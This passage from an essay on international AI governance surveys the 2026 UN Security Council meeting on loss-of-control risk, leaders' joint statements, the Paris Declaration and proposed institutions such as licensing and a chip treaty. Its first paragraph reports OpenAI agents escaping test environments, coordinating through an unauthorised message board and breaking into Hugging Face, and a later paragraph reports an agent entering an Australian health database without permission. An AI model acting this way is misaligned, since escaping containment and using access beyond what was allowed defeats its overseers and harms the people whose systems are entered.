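An incident that July gave governments a reason to discuss losing control of AI. Agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. He had already named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

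The Security Council met on 23 September at the request of France, which held its presidency. It was the Council's first formal meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Its formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 had dealt more generally with the technology's effects on peace and security.

In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) describe company heads pleading for regulation of their own technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if people managed it poorly. He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted to prevent one company or country from holding all the power. Their testimony has some legal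 value, because a government whose leading developers say this to the Security Council can hardly call the threat unforeseeable.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, came closest to stating the claim of people outside the few states creating the risk. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he objected that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions about AI, and said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. These measures would make everyone safer, but they wouldn't by themselves satisfy his principle, because national regulators could adopt all of them without giving Nigerians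 a vote or a seat.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the early atomic age. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and said that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand and control them.

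China supported shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, by 尚 and 谭 (2026) of the state news agency Xinhua. The article doesn't mention any limit that China offered to accept. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and wanted any international dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments.

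### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global governance structure. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", but that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. President Trump had rejected international controls the day before, while the United States was trying to win the race with China.

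There are respectable arguments for this position. Models change within months, while UN negotiations take years. If a global body worked by consensus, as Russia wants, any government could block a new limit or prevent the body from correcting a bad one. If American companies obeyed limits that a secret project elsewhere ignored, less careful developers might take the lead. American voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but not an international regulator. If AI brings the medicines its developers hope for, delay will lead to deaths in poor countries too.

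These are good reasons to design an institution carefully, but they don't explain why people outside the frontier states should have no influence over a risk to their lives. Kratsios's offer covers the benefits of AI but leaves Americans to judge the danger. It also isn't a guarantee of access, since his government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June.

### What other governments asked for

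Two days before the Security Council met, a group of leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for independent evaluation and compulsory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They didn't propose any thresholds or say who should choose them.

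The original 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Those countries have about 500 million people, roughly 8% of the outside population. Kenya and South Africa signed, but Nigeria, Indonesia and all the countries of Latin America, South Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands did not. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the United States and China still had not.

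Some leaders of poorer countries have asked for both safety and access to AI. allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate* reports that Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, told an earlier Security Council debate that the world urgently needed international regulation of AI and fair access to it. The leaders' call also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This fits the surveys in which Brazilians, Indians and South Africans wanted international rules but cared less about safety than Germans did.

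In November, France hosted a smaller meeting of governments and companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Sierra Leone, Bahrain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not sign. The developers that signed promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help regulators in countries such as Nigeria.

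The governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Such laws would be useful to outsiders, but they concern damage that has already happened, and one of their stated purposes is to give AI companies legal certainty. The safety standards in the declaration are those that national authorities set or recognise, and for an American company the authority would normally be American.

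The leaders' call and the Paris Declaration both treat the danger from AI as a problem that countries share. Neither mentions consent or says that some countries are imposing the danger on others. This wording makes it easier for companies and allies of the United States to sign, but it leaves out the complaint that Australia made about fallout and that island states have made about emissions. During climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why his country could not wait for conclusive evidence of the danger.

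Australia may have the best reason to revive its old complaint. On the day of the Security Council meeting, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The intrusion was far from a catastrophe, but it gave Australians evidence, rather than a forecast, of a foreign AI system acting inside their country without permission.

### What the UN can do

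The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China could therefore each block a limit on their own developers. The council could still discuss the risk to people in other countries, such as Nigeria, but it could not take binding action that either state opposed. The five permanent members are also the five states that tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

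The General Assembly gave other countries a larger part in August 2025, when it created the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. Its membership is much broader than that of most expert surveys on AI risk. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the experts, and the United States was one of two that voted against.

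Neither body can control ε. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the dialogue is open to every government but gives them no vote on what a company may release. Both also exclude military AI.

The panel could still help outside states, as the expert review of 2013–2015 helped small island states win the 1.5 °C limit. It could publish an independent estimate of the risk and say which evidence developers had withheld. But outside states don't yet have a treaty negotiation in which to use these findings.

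### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China, the two main frontier states, had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result of the talks as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Warning each other about incidents would not limit how much risk either country's developers may take.

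An agreement on limits between the two countries could reduce the danger more than anything Nigeria or Norway can do alone. If each government trusted the other to stop at the same limit, neither would have to run large risks to avoid falling behind. People everywhere would be safer, just as the 1963 test ban protected countries that had no part in negotiating it.

The two governments would still have a reason to accept too much risk. In the earlier example, an AI system brought benefits worth 8.2 million lives, and the break-even risk of extinction was 0.1% for the whole world but 2.4% for a United States that kept all the benefit and counted only its own dead. If the United States and China decided together and shared the whole benefit, they would count 1.74 billion deaths:

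8.2 million / 1.74 billion ≈ 0.47%

Cooperation would remove most of the gap between the American figure and the global one, but the two countries would still accept nearly five times as much risk as the world should.

A deal between them would reduce the danger, but it would also leave other countries dependent on their goodwill, so the complaint about domination would still apply. Either government could withdraw, or both could relax the limit, without consulting anyone else. If they agreed to warn each other about incidents, that agreement wouldn't require OpenAI or the US government to warn Australia that an agent had entered its database.

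Outside states could reasonably welcome such a deal while asking for additions. The United States and China could publish their limit, send incident reports to the UN panel, let other states join, and promise not to loosen the limit without giving notice and hearing objections. These additions would give Nigerians, for example, information and a chance to contest a decision before it took effect, though not a veto, and they would not slow the original negotiations much.

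### Proposed institutions and the say they give outsiders

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) sets out four institutions that could govern frontier AI. The plan relies on control of advanced chips. Only five to ten companies can afford the largest training runs, and many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. If developers found a way to build dangerous systems with much less computing power, all four institutions would weaken.

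| Institution | Who would set the limit | What outside populations would get |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing | The frontier state's regulator | Protection from a strict regulator, but no vote |
| International inspection agency | Member states, under the agency's voting rules | Possible votes and access to evidence |
| Treaty on advanced chips | Mainly states that control the chip supply | Fewer dangerous developers, and chips if they comply |
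| Allied development project | The United States and its partners | Influence and benefits for allies |

Under national licensing, a developer would have to notify the government before a large training run and, eventually, get permission to start it. Inspectors could send coded challenges to chips in a data centre to check whether anyone was secretly using them, without seeing the work. National licensing is the quickest way to restrain developers, but a new administration can undo it, just as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. People in other countries would gain some influence if the regulator had to take possible deaths abroad into account and hear objections from other governments.

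Outside states could also require a licence for AI sold in their own markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, wants every country to exclude companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion could put real financial pressure on a developer only in a large market such as India, not one the size of Tuvalu. The pressure works only if it changes what the company builds, because an excluded model could still cause a global catastrophe from a data centre in Texas.

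Belfield's inspection agency would monitor these national systems and help countries share the benefits of AI. It offers outsiders the most, provided that it adopts only some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's rules. The nuclear agency reserves some of its 35 board seats for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Its inspections are compulsory for states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear states choose which civilian sites to open. Under the same rules, an AI agency's inspections would be compulsory for countries such as Kenya, but the United States and China would choose which of their sites it could inspect.

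The agency would have to inspect the frontier states first. It could also require separate majorities of frontier states and other states to loosen the limit, so that neither group alone could expose the other to more danger. The United States would be reluctant to join, and its current government has rejected the idea outright. The agency might therefore have to begin with incident reports and shared tests, which some American companies have already accepted.

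Under the chip treaty, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of AI. This would benefit everyone by reducing the number of places where a catastrophe could start. However, outside states that joined would give up the chance to build unregulated frontier AI, and with it a source of bargaining power. The 1968 nuclear treaty made a similar division, and in return the nuclear states promised to share civilian technology and to negotiate disarmament. Many other countries think the nuclear states have not kept the second promise, so outside states would have good reason to ask for votes on ε before signing the chip treaty.

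The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by companies or single countries. It would give Canadians and Japanese a say they now lack. Nigerians and Indonesians would gain only if the partners chose to include them, and China might respond by speeding up its own work.

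AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This would make them less dependent on the United States and China and give them something to trade in negotiations, but it would also make them frontier states. If a model built by Canada and European countries carried a 0.1% risk of human extinction, people in Nigeria would have the same complaint against those governments that they now have against the United States and China.
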